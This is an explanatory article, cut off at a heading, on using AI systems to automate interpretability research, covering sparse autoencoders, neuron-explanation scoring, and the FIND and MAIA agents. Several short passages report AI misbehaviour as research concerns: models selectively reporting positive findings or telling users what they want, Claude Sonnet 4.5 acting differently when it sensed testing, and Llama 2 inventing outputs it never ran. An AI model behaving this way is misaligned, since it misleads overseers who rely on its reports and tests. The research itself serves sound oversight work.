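# AI agents as interpretability researchers: the plan to understand frontier models by automation

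## Why people cannot read a frontier model by hand, and what is proposed instead

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Most of this research now concerns language models, which repeatedly predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) of a text. Developers write the procedure that trains a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, until its predictions are good. Nobody writes the method by which the finished model adds two numbers or refuses a request. The developers of the Claude models conceded in a 2025 post, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, that they do not understand how the models do most of what they do.

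Developers can test a model from the outside quickly and cheaply, but a test only shows what the model did on the inputs that someone thought to try. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that such tests can show that a model has a capability but never that it lacks one, and that a model's outputs may hide its aims. People also cannot assume that a model works the way they would. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) give the example of a small network trained on modular addition, in which sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. The network learned a strategy based on Fourier transforms that researchers understood only in retrospect.

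### Recording, guessing, testing

Anyone who has a model's files can record every number the model computes while it processes a text, and overwrite any of them. These numbers, called activations, come without labels, so researchers have to work out what they represent. Sharkey and colleagues split this work into three steps: breaking the network into components, proposing what each component does, and testing the proposal.

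A researcher might run the model on thousands of texts, record one component's activation, and look at the texts where it was highest. If they are all about court cases, the obvious guess is that the component has to do with law. But the evidence so far is only a correlation, and a model can carry information that no later step uses. The researcher therefore makes a causal intervention, changing the activation and checking whether the output changes as it should if the guess is right.

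What the components are depends on the architecture, and nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each token and passes it up through a stack of layers. Each layer computes two updates and adds them to the list:

h(after layer) = h(before layer) + attention update + MLP update

Because layers only add, the final list is a sum of contributions, and a researcher can ask what each part added. The attention update comes from *attention heads*, which move information between positions in the text. One well-studied head, for example, copies information about each token to the next position. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) contains the neurons, and its update works on one position at a time.

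A *neuron* is a single unit whose activation researchers can record. A neuron for the concept of blue would have a high activation on the word "blue" and almost none elsewhere, and artificially raising that activation would push the model's text towards blue things. But many neurons respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is that a model stores more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts have to share them. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis for large language models.

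Researchers have therefore moved from neurons to *features*. A feature is a direction in the space of activations, a particular mixture of many numbers, that they take to stand for one concept: by adding or subtracting one such direction they can push a model towards or away from refusing requests. To find features in bulk they train a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second network that rewrites activations as a short list of active features from a large dictionary. On a line of Python code, an SAE might replace thousands of numbers with a few dozen active features, one of which turns out to mark code that reads and writes files. The encoder of the SAE turns the activations h into a much longer list z in which nearly every entry is zero, and the decoder D turns z back into an approximation of h. In its standard form, training minimises

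‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the squared term is the reconstruction error, ‖z‖₁ adds up the sizes of the entries in z and so penalises long lists of active features, and λ sets the balance between the two. The features come out of this as bare vectors. Somebody still has to work out what each one means.

A *circuit* is a set of components that together carry out one behaviour. The standard example is the induction circuit, which continues repeated patterns, such as by predicting C after A B C A B. In a small two-layer model, this circuit consists of two attention heads. The earlier head stores, at the position of C, the information that the previous token was B. When the model reaches the second B, the induction head uses that information to find C and makes it the likely next token. In larger models, the same behaviour involves more components.

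Two further tools come up constantly. The *logit lens* applies the model's last step, which turns the final list of numbers into scores for every possible token, to the list at some middle layer. In a twelve-layer model working on A B C A B, it might show C entering the top twenty candidates at layer 6 and reaching first place at the end. This is a way of reading activations and tests nothing causally. *Activation patching* does. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If a researcher copies one component's activation from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run, and the answer moves towards "Rome", that component carries information about the city. The size of the effect is

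effect = M(normal run) − M(patched run)

where M is some measure of the output, such as how strongly the model prefers "Paris" to "Rome".

Researchers can use such interventions to test whether a circuit is necessary (the behaviour degrades without it) and sufficient (it reproduces the behaviour when they corrupt everything outside it). Few circuits pass both tests and stay small. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of a behaviour's variance.

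### The amount of work

Llama-3.1 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, has 80 layers with 28,672 neurons in each, according to the architecture table in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). That makes 2,293,760 neurons. If a researcher spent one hour on each and worked 2,000 hours a year, the job would take about 1,150 years. The hour is only an illustration, but even at six minutes per neuron the job would take about 115 years. The largest model in the same family has 126 layers with 53,248 neurons in each, or about 6.7 million in total.

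The researcher would then have a list of neurons, each described on its own. But behaviour comes from neurons acting together, and 2.3 million neurons form about 2.6 trillion pairs. Features are easier to describe than neurons, but there are no fewer of them. Llama-3.1 70B represents each token with a list of 8,192 numbers, and for the middle layers of a model researchers usually train dictionaries with four to eight times that many features. At that ratio, dictionaries for all 80 layers would hold between 2.6 and 5.2 million features.

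Anthropic reported in 2025 that a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits its tracing method found, even for prompts of only tens of words, and that the method captured only a fraction of the model's computation. The reasoning of modern models runs to thousands of words. If the effort grew in proportion to length, which is probably optimistic, a single such text would take hundreds of hours. Anthropic thought it would need a better method and perhaps AI help in making sense of the results. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, had already concluded that tracing computation by hand quickly becomes infeasible as models grow, and that robust automated interpretation of trillion-parameter models was still an open challenge.

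### Handing the work to AI systems

The proposal is that AI systems should do this research while people set the goals and audit the results. Barez and colleagues state the assumption behind automated interpretability, which is that manual analysis is the bottleneck. This is open to doubt, because extra labour helps most where people already know what a good answer looks like. Sharkey and colleagues argue that current methods of taking a network apart lack solid theoretical foundations. If they are right, AI systems might produce many careful descriptions of the wrong parts.

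How much this objection matters depends on the kind of AI system, because the proposal covers several that have little in common. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes a range of autonomy from fixed one-shot workflows to fully autonomous agents.

In a one-shot pipeline, a language model receives prepared evidence once, such as the texts that most activated a feature, and writes an explanation. The procedure is the same for every feature, so it is easy to run on millions of them. But if the evidence fits two explanations equally well, the language model cannot obtain the text that would distinguish them.

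An interpretability agent is a language model (its backbone) with tools for experimenting on another model, the subject model. It chooses an experiment, reads the result and revises its hypothesis. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) presents one such system, InterpAgent, which links each hypothesis to tests and records the outcomes. Barez and colleagues sketch how an agent could investigate a model that conceals a gender bias. The agent checks whether the activations carry information about gender in a context that should be neutral, builds a direction from what it finds, and shifts the activations along that direction to test whether the model uses it.

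Activation-reading models need no experiments. Developers train a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in plain text. For example, if the other model has just read an instruction to sound briefly triumphant, the activation-reading model should answer that the coming reply will sound self-assured. It answers immediately, but the answer may depend more on a good guess about the original prompt than on anything in the activations that the prompt alone would not reveal.

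A general AI researcher could take on a whole research project in any field, including interpretability. It could conclude that sparse autoencoders are the wrong tool and invent another. An interpretability agent mostly works with the tools and questions that people have given it, so the worry about describing the wrong parts applies most to pipelines and tool-using agents. A general researcher might avoid this problem, but it would be much harder to supervise. Good feature labels from a pipeline are therefore weak evidence that an AI system could run a research programme.

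### Four claims in one bet

Someone who expects AI systems to explain frontier models, meaning the most capable models of the day, is betting on four things at once:

1. AI can do the work.
2. Checking a finding costs less than making it.
3. The method improves as fast as subject models grow.
4. The AI systems report their findings honestly.

The people who make the bet do not always separate these four claims, but separating them is useful because each can fail while the other three hold.

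The claim that AI can do the work is the easiest to test on small cases but also the easiest to overstate from those results, because labelling a component is a much smaller job than explaining how thousands of components produce a behaviour.

Much of the argument depends on the claim that checking an explanation is far less work than finding one, and the nonprofit research group Transluce builds its case for AI oversight on this claim. Finding a circuit may take days, while patching it and looking at the output takes minutes. But a wrong or partial explanation can pass such a test. Barez and colleagues give the example of networks trained on group operations, a topic in algebra. Chughtai and colleagues proposed an explanation of how the networks worked in 2023. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and proposed a different one, and in 2025 Wu and colleagues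 showed that both were incomplete. Careful researchers produced these incomplete explanations even though the task was narrow and mathematical. The plan needs quick checks that catch errors of this sort too, and an intervention on a handful of inputs often will not.

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* gives reasons to be optimistic about the pace of improvement. Better language models should produce sharper hypotheses and better test cases, and larger feature dictionaries should give them more to work with. These are expectations, and the same progress also produces larger models to interpret. From the 70-billion-parameter Llama model to the largest one, the number of neurons nearly triples, but the number of pairs of neurons grows more than eightfold, so an agent that keeps up with the number of components may still fall behind on their interactions.

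Honest reporting would matter even if the other three claims were secure. Barez and colleagues warn that language models used to automate this work may report positive results selectively or fit an explanation to what the user seems to want. Selective reporting is worse than ordinary error in one respect, because it hides the failed tests that would have exposed a mistake. It also weakens the claim about checking, since a person who can check only a sample relies on the reports to decide where to look.

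### Two meanings of understanding

How much of this has to be true depends on the goal. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to accomplish other practical goals. Predicting behaviour and accomplishing other practical goals are very different projects, and people use phrases like "understanding frontier models" for both.

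One approach is full reverse engineering, which Barez and colleagues call ambitious interpretability. It aims for a complete, predictive account of the algorithms inside a model. Its supporters argue that only such an account could rule out hidden failures, but they concede that current tools fall far short of producing one. The results so far come mainly from small, controlled settings.

The other project is to answer particular safety questions and leave the rest of the model unexplained. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when there were signs that it was being tested, which made its safety tests hard to interpret. Researchers found a direction in its activations that they could use to suppress its awareness of being tested, and then tested it again. They could check whether the intervention worked without fully understanding how the model recognises a test.

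For a question of this kind, the bet is fairly modest, since the AI system has to find only one thing and the finding itself provides a way to test it. For reverse engineering, all four claims have to hold across millions of components. Some safety questions look particular but also require a broad search. For example, a confident "no" to "Does this model have a mechanism for deceiving its users?" requires something close to a complete search. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that has examined 30% of a model's computations and found no circuit for deception. Such a circuit could be in the other 70%, so the team should state which part it searched and claim nothing about the rest.

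## 2022 to 2024: language models write explanations for neurons and features

Before 2022, programs that labelled neurons automatically chose each label from a list that researchers had drawn up. In a network that classifies photographs, such a program might label one neuron "dog" and another "grass", but it had no label for a neuron that responds to grass only when an animal is nearby. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, replaced the list with free text. Their system, MILAN, took the 15 images that activated a neuron most, marked the regions responsible, and searched for the description d with the highest value of

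log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

Here E is the set of marked regions, p(d | E) is the probability that a person looking at them would write d, and p(d) is the probability that a person would write d regardless of the neuron. Subtracting the p(d) term favours specific descriptions over stock phrases, and λ sets how strongly.

To estimate these probabilities, the team trained models on 60,000 descriptions people had written of about 20,000 neurons in seven vision models. On a network left out of the training, MILAN's descriptions matched the human ones more closely than those of a program that chose from a fixed list (0.38 against 0.24 on BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are). But MILAN sometimes mislabelled unfamiliar things, such as calling brass instruments noodle dishes. *CoSy* (2024) also points out that MILAN was hard to use on other tasks because it depended on a hand-labelled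 dataset.

### GPT-4 explains GPT-2

A large language model can describe what a set of texts have in common without a special dataset. In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to explain every MLP neuron in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters. It has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons, or 307,200 in total. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, describe the procedure, which went roughly as follows:

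1. The researchers ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 and recorded each neuron's activation on every token.
2. For each neuron, GPT-4 received the five excerpts with the highest activations, as a list of tokens with a number beside each, and wrote a short explanation such as "days of the week".
3. GPT-4 then acted as a simulator. It saw the explanation and some further excerpts, but no real activations, and predicted the neuron's activation on each token.
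4. The score was the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

If aᵢ is the real activation on token i, sᵢ the simulated one, and ā and s̄ their averages, the score is

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²)

A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly with the real activations, and 0 means that there is no linear relationship. Suppose a neuron responds to legal words, and GPT-4 has to predict its activations from one of two explanations:

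| Token | Real activation | Predicted from "legal words" | Predicted from "short words" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| senior | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| judge | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| was | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| guilty | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Each column averages 3. The real activations differ from that average by −3, −3, 7, −3 and 2, and the "legal words" predictions by −3, −1, 5, −3 and 2. The products of each pair add up to 9 + 3 + 35 + 9 + 4 = 60. The squared differences add up to 80 and 48, so the score is 60/√(80 × 48), or about 0.97. For "short words", the products add up to 5 and the squared differences to 30, so the score is 5/√(80 × 30), or about 0.10. The score ignores scale, so it would still be 0.97 if the simulator had predicted a tenth of every value in the "legal words" column.

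This is a test of correlation only. Bills and colleagues also had a causal version, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of university course notes, explain. It replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones while GPT-2 runs:

ablation score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(average)

D(simulated) is how much GPT-2's output changes after this replacement, and D(average) is how much it changes if the neuron is instead held at its average activation. An explanation that allowed a perfect simulation would score 1. This test took a lot of compute, so the researchers mostly used correlation, which they found was a reasonable proxy.

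Most explanations scored poorly, with an average of about 0.15 according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reused the data. OpenAI reported that more than 1,000 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8, but conceded that most of these neurons were not very interesting. Some of the low scores were due to GPT-4, since human explanations scored higher. But the human explanations also scored low, which suggests that many neurons have no short explanation.

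Lee and colleagues tested whether a better prompt would help. They replaced the long list of numbers with ordinary text followed by the most strongly activating tokens, which cut the prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959. The average score on random neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125 with GPT-3.5 as the explainer, but only from 0.121 to 0.124 with GPT-4. Five of the researchers also rated explanations by eye, for neurons that OpenAI's method had explained fairly well. They gave GPT-4's explanations about 4.4 out of 5, although explanations of neurons chosen in the same way had simulation scores of only about 0.23. Apparently, an explanation can look right beside a few highlighted examples and still predict activations poorly.

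OpenAI presented the work as a step towards automating alignment research, a goal it assigned to a dedicated Superalignment team later in 2023. It expected explanations to improve as models became more intelligent, and scores did rise slowly with the explainer's capability. But Atkinson and Feucht report that scores fell sharply as the subject model grew, and OpenAI suspected that the later layers of large models were harder to explain. This was early evidence that the method does not improve as fast as subject models grow, at least for explanations of single neurons.

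One experiment suggested that explanations scored poorly partly because neurons are hard to explain. The researchers started from random directions in the activation space of layer 10 and adjusted them step by step to make them easier to explain. The resulting directions scored an average of 0.718, against 0.147 for the neurons in that layer. The comparison is biased towards the directions, because the researchers had optimised them for this score. Still, the result gave researchers a reason to try the same explanation method on sparse autoencoder features.

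### Millions of features, and cheaper scores

Scoring was the obstacle to doing this at scale, because a simulator has to predict a number for every token. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, estimated that interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 features would have cost about $200,000 with earlier methods, but could be done for $1,300 with its own pipeline and an open model. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version of EleutherAI's pipeline and puts the cost of generating explanations at $200 per million features. Transluce also cut costs, by fine-tuning a small Llama model to write the explanations.

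Paulo and colleagues recorded feature activations over 10 million tokens of web text. For each feature, they gave Llama 3.1 70B a set of 40 excerpts, each 32 tokens long with the activating tokens emphasised, and had it write an explanation. When the excerpts showed only the strongest activations, the explanations were precise but missed the feature's weaker uses. When the excerpts came evenly from every level of activation, the explanations could be too broad to mean much. Sampling at random from a wide range produced explanations that covered more of what the feature did but sometimes described its strongest examples less well.

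Better prompts would not fix some of the pipeline's problems. Excerpts of 32 tokens are too short for a feature that depends on text several paragraphs earlier. In a dictionary of 131,000 features per layer for Google's Gemma 2 9B, an average of 15% of the features never activated on the sample, so there were no examples to show the explainer.

For scoring, the researchers gave up on predicting exact activations. An SAE feature is active in fewer than 0.01% of contexts, so most of what an explanation has to get right is whether the feature is active at all. They proposed five scores:

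| Score | What the scoring model does |
|---|---|
| Detection | Decides from the explanation whether an excerpt activates the feature |
| Fuzzing | Decides whether the marked tokens in an excerpt are the ones that activate it |
| Surprisal | Predicts the text of an excerpt with and without the explanation, which should help more on activating excerpts |
| Embedding | Turns the explanation and the excerpts into vectors and compares them |
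| Intervention | Judges whether changing the feature makes the subject model write text that fits the explanation |

Detection and fuzzing catch different mistakes. Suppose a feature activates on "back" in sentences about returning somewhere, and the explanation is "the word 'back'". The explanation would do well at fuzzing, because "back" is the activating token. It would do worse at detection, because the scoring model would wrongly predict that the feature activates on a sentence about back pain.

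Intervention scoring is the only one of the five that tests causation. The subject model writes one continuation normally and another while the researchers change the feature, and the score is

S = average of [log p(z | changed text) − log p(z | normal text)]

where z is the explanation and p is the probability that the scoring model assigns to it. The score is high if the changed text makes the explanation much easier to guess. A very strong intervention could achieve this trivially by making the model repeat one word, so researchers should compare interventions of equal strength. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a Gemma feature that made the model write words about reputation. No simple description fitted the texts that activated it, and its detection score was only 0.6. A pipeline that looked only at inputs would have marked it as a poorly explained feature, although its effect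 on the output was easy to describe.

By the end of 2024, labelling a feature was very cheap, but the labels were hard to trust. When OpenAI released features from GPT-4, it said in *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* that it had no good ways to check whether interpretations were valid.

### Errors behind a score of 0.8

Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested the best of the GPT-2 explanations in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). They sampled 300 of the about 1,700 neurons, 0.6% of the total, whose explanations scored at least 0.8. For each explanation, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put each one in a sentence. The researchers checked whether the neuron activated on those words or phrases. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and checked whether that text fitted the explanation.

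The explanations had a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50. About a third of the words that matched an explanation did not activate its neuron, and the explanations missed half of the text that activated the neurons. For example, a neuron explained as "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.56. Random pairings of neurons and explanations scored zero, so the explanations did contain real information.

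The original scoring missed these errors because it used only ten excerpts, five with top activations and five random ones. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that activates only on "2000", with the explanation "years 2000 and 2001". Half of the explanation is wrong, but the score will fall only if "2001" turns up in the random excerpts. If a fraction q of excerpts contain it, the probability of this is

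1 − (1 − q)⁵ ≈ 5q

With "2001" in one excerpt out of a thousand, the wrong explanation would escape about 99.5% of the time.

In defense of Bills and colleagues, they claimed only that an explanation scoring 0.8 covered most of a neuron's strongest activations, while Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero. Some of the missing recall could therefore come from weak activations that the explanation was not meant to describe. This difference does not account for the missing precision, since a neuron for days of the week should activate on "Thursday".

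The causal test went worse. The researchers chose tasks that GPT-2 did perfectly, involving years, verb tenses, units of measurement and capital cities. They selected neurons by GPT-4's explanations, by how closely each neuron's activation tracked the relevant words, or at random. For the prompt "The year after 2023 is", for example, they used activation patching to give the selected neurons the activations they had on "The year after 2000 is", then checked whether the answer changed to 2001.

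On most tasks, the neurons selected by explanation had about as much effect as random ones. Only number-related neurons did better, and even they had far less effect than the neurons selected by tracking. Huang and colleagues never found a task on which changing a single neuron changed the answer in the predicted way, but the tracking method found much more influential groups among the same neurons. In the first layer, its top 20% of neurons accounted for 80% of the causal effect. The explanations were therefore a poor guide to which neurons mattered, even where a simple measurement could find them.

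Huang and colleagues also doubted that ordinary language was suitable for explanations. More than 30% of the GPT-2 explanations contained the phrase "related to", and it is unclear whether a label like "mentions of pizza and related food items" includes pasta. They suggested a more formal language, perhaps a programming language. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduced a structured language for describing features. Its descriptions were as accurate as ordinary-language ones on the paper's benchmarks, and they were shorter and more consistent. In user studies, they helped people understand what features did. Such a description may still be wrong, but it is easier to say what would count as an error.

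### Explanations for an untrained network

Huang and colleagues studied neurons, and SAE features might deserve their scores more. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using models with random parameters, which had not learned anything. If the scores measure how well a method has uncovered what a model learned, they should be much lower for these models than for trained ones.

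They used the Pythia models, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one variant, they replaced every parameter with random noise of the same mean and variance as the trained parameters. In another, they kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input, and randomised everything else. They also used the models as they were before the first training step. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, so that no token had a consistent representation.

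For every variant, they trained SAEs at several layers or at all of them, sampled 100 features from each SAE, and had Llama 3.1 70B explain and score them. The main measure was the fuzzing score, which is the probability that the scoring model ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5. On the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped across layers, while the control stayed close to 0.5.

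Even a random network turns the same token into similar activations each time it appears, so an SAE can find a direction for "dog". Llama can then write the label "the word 'dog'" and use it to identify the right tokens almost perfectly. The control had no such directions. Heap and colleagues suspect that random networks largely preserve structure already in the text, or may even add some of their own, but they leave the exact mechanism open.

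They did find a difference in how abstract the features were. For each feature, they measured how widely its activation was spread over different tokens:

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

where pₜ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t. A feature that activates only on "dog" has H = 0, and one that activates equally on eight tokens has H = 3 if the logarithm is to base 2. In the trained models, H rose in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract things. In the randomised models it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. Spread over tokens is a rough measure of abstraction, since a feature that activates on unrelated tokens would also score highly, and the control did.

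SAE features can still be meaningful, and Heap and colleagues accept that some features in trained models clearly come from learned computation. Even for a feature of a random network, the label "the word 'dog'" may be accurate. Their result is about average scores, and a high average might come from thousands of easy single-word features. The averages separated trained models from random ones better when the models were small. The gap was wider at 70 million parameters than at 6.9 billion, and an earlier test by Bricken and colleagues on one-layer transformers had also separated the two well. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs recovered far more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. But average scores mostly fail to separate trained from random versions of the larger language models, whose interpretation people want to automate. Heap and colleagues recommend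 routine comparisons with randomised models and more direct measures of abstraction.

### What a stricter check costs

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tests the scores used to judge explanations by altering a correct explanation in two ways. The extra labels test adds random inputs to the ones the explanation covers, doubling their number, as if the explanation had become too general. The missing labels test removes correct inputs, as if it had become too specific. A useful score should drop in both cases, but most commonly used scores fail at least one test.

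EleutherAI had noticed a related weakness in its own methods, which is that random counterexamples usually differ so much from the activating texts that even a vague explanation is enough to tell them apart. For example, if a feature activates on "stop" only after "don't", the explanation "the word 'stop'" will pass easily when the counterexamples don't contain "stop" at all. The problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and features become more specific. One remedy EleutherAI proposed is to take counterexamples from similar features, so that an explanation has to be more precise to pass.

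The most direct way to check an explanation is to show people inputs from the neuron's whole range of activations, ask whether the explanation fits each one, and compare their answers with the activations. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) does this for vision models. Labelling a set of 50,000 images costs about $600 for one neuron and one explanation, and checking a few thousand neurons could cost about $1 million. Paulo and colleagues' pipeline wrote explanations for $200 per million features, or a fiftieth of a cent each. A thorough human check here therefore costs about three million times as much as writing the explanation, though the comparison is loose because the human raters looked at images and the language model read text. This is a problem for the claim that checking a finding costs less than making it. *Beyond Top Activations* reduces the cost by choosing the most informative images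 for people to label. It also corrects for the raters' mistakes, which can badly distort the score when a concept is rare.

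## 2023 to 2024: agents that choose their own experiments

Huang and colleagues describe an imaginary neuron that is explained as responding to "years 2000 and 2001" but does not activate on "2001". A one-shot pipeline can easily miss this error. A language model that could run the subject model itself could write a sentence containing "2001", see no activation, and remove "2001" from the explanation.

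An interpretability agent forms a hypothesis, builds an input that could refute it, reads the result and revises. Its choice of inputs matters a great deal, because an agent that tries only inputs it expects to agree with its hypothesis will confirm almost anything.

### Finding a hidden concept in four rounds

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) tested whether language models could run this loop. In one example, GPT-4 had to work out which concept a hidden function responded to. It could only enter words and read a number for each, where a number near 1 meant that the word was related to the concept.

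| Round | Words with a clear response | Words below 0.01 | GPT-4's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | car (0.98) | cat, dog, fish, tree, house | No pattern yet |
| 2 | bicycle (0.41) | airplane, love, hate, happiness, sadness | Something to do with transport |
| 3 | bus (0.98), train (0.13) | boat, walking, running, swimming, lion, television | Ground transport, specifically vehicles |
| 4 | motorcycle (0.95), scooter (0.54) | helicopter, submarine | Ground transport vehicles |

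In the last round, GPT-4 tried to refute its hypothesis by testing the helicopter and the submarine, since a high score for either would have disproved it. The hidden concept was road transport, so GPT-4's answer was close but too broad. Trains are ground vehicles too, but "train" had scored only 0.13, and GPT-4 did not follow up on that clue by testing "tram" or "railway".

In another example, the function stayed at 9.7, dropped steeply around x = 5.7 and then stayed at 0.7. GPT-4 found both levels and tested every whole number from −50 to 50, which gave 8.05 at x = 5, 3.81 at 6 and 1.23 at 7. The experiments were well chosen, but GPT-4 misread the results and reported that the drop lay between −6 and 0.

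### Functions with known answers

FIND is a benchmark of 1,000 such functions on numbers, 1,000 on strings of text and 275 on words. Because the researchers wrote the functions, they had the ground truth that is missing for real neurons.

They made some functions harder on purpose. They added noise to 15% of the numeric functions, and corrupted 15% by replacing the values on part of the number line with noise around the function's average. For the functions on words, an open language model called Vicuna-13B played the part of a network component. To imitate a neuron for a concept, Vicuna judged whether each word was related to it, and the function returned

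s = p₁/(p₀ + p₁)

where p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities that Vicuna gave to the answers "1" (related) and "0" (unrelated). Other functions applied a factual rule, such as turning a country into its capital. Each of the 25 rules also had two corrupted versions that returned "undefined" for one group of inputs, for example countries in South America.

The agents described the functions in words, in code or in both. For numeric functions, the researchers compared the agent's code g with the true function f between −128 and 128, and counted it as a success if

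average of (f − g)² / average of f² < 0.1

For string functions, the code had to give exactly the right output on ten test inputs. A fine-tuned version of Vicuna scored each verbal description by using it to pick which of three examples came from the function. Random guessing would score 0.33. On a sample of the word functions, Vicuna's scores had a correlation of about 0.9 with those of people doing the same task.

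The researchers also gave GPT-4 ten prepared words for each word function, two related to it and eight unrelated. In the one-shot version, GPT-4 had to answer from these words alone. In a third version, GPT-4 started with these words and could then run experiments.

| GPT-4's task | Agent alone | One-shot | Agent with prepared words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric functions, code | 0.33 | not tested | not tested |
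| String functions, code | 0.23 | not tested | not tested |
| String functions, description | 0.82 | not tested | not tested |
| Concepts, description | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Factual rules, description | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 |

For concepts, the agent did much worse than the one-shot version. It tended to start with words like "apple" and "dog", which reveal nothing if the concept is arachnids, and it often failed to find a word that did. Experiments helped most with the factual rules, once the agent had a good starting point. Overall, Schwettmann and colleagues reported that the GPT-4 agent failed on 48% of functions. Weaker models did worse, and Llama 2 often made up a function's outputs without running it.

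The agent was worst at finding exceptions. On the corrupted factual rules, it almost always missed the corruption and described the function as if the rule held everywhere, even though it had been told that the rule might fail for some inputs. If a rule about countries fails only in South America, an agent that tries ten countries at random has about an even chance of never trying one there. This is a problem for safety because a hidden behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances is the same kind of exception.

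These errors had little effect on the scores. Only two of the ten test examples for a corrupted rule came from the corrupted part, and the average score was even slightly higher for corrupted rules than for intact ones. The numeric test would also count GPT-4's code for the curve with the misplaced drop as a success, because its error is about 0.04 by the formula above.

### MAIA, an agent for vision models

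FIND's functions were stand-ins. Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, moved on to real neurons with a system called MAIA. Its backbone was GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that could take images as input. Given a question about a vision model, MAIA wrote short Python programs that combined several tools:

- a search for the 15 images in a large dataset that most activated a neuron
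- a text-to-image model, Stable Diffusion, to make new test images
- an image editor, for example to put antelope horns on a horse
- a second copy of GPT-4V that described images without knowing MAIA's hypotheses
- a log of earlier experiments

Suppose the images that most activate a neuron all show people in bow ties. The neuron might respond to the tie, to formal clothes or to faces above a collar. MAIA could generate an image of a dog in a bow tie, then replace the tie with a plain shirt and see whether the activation falls.

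The researchers had MAIA describe 100 neurons in each of three models: ResNet-152, which classifies images; the image half of CLIP, which matches images with captions; and DINO, which learned from unlabelled images. Eight interpretability researchers used the same tools to describe a quarter of these neurons, typically running about seven rounds of experiments but as many as 39 for the hardest ones. The main one-shot comparison was MILAN, the 2022 system that labelled neurons from the images that activated them most.

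In the most direct test of usefulness, people read a description of a neuron and tried to pick which of four sets of images strongly activated it. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Subject model | MILAN | MAIA | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 66% | 79% | 85% |
| CLIP | 57% | 65% | 70% |
| DINO | 48% | 67% | 81% |

On every model, MAIA did better than MILAN and worse than the experts, much worse on DINO. Rott Shaham and colleagues call its descriptions comparable to those of experts, a claim their other main test supports better. In that test, GPT-4 used the descriptions to write prompts for images that should or should not activate the neuron, and the researchers measured the real activations. For images that should activate it, the average activation on ResNet-152 was 3.50 with MAIA's descriptions, 2.99 with MILAN's and 4.15 with the experts'. MAIA was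 slightly ahead of the experts on CLIP and almost level with them on DINO.

CLIP-Dissect, a better one-shot method than MILAN, came close to MAIA on ResNet-152 and CLIP. The gap in activation between images that should and should not activate the neuron was slightly larger for CLIP-Dissect than for MAIA on both models (2.23 against 2.17 on ResNet-152, and 1.81 against 1.66 on CLIP). MAIA was clearly better only on DINO. For many ordinary neurons, experiments may therefore add little to carefully examining the images that activate them most.

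The researchers also built 85 synthetic neurons from an object detector, so that they knew what each one responded to. Some responded to a single concept, such as stripes, some to either of two, such as a dog or a car, and some to a concept only when another was present, such as a dog with a leash. Online judges who saw the true label beside two descriptions preferred MAIA's to MILAN's in 73% of comparisons and to the experts' in 53%. The detector could recognise only fairly simple concepts, so the synthetic set had no equivalents of real neurons that respond to edges, or to the spoked pattern that flowers and bicycle wheels share.

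### Dogs on the wrong background

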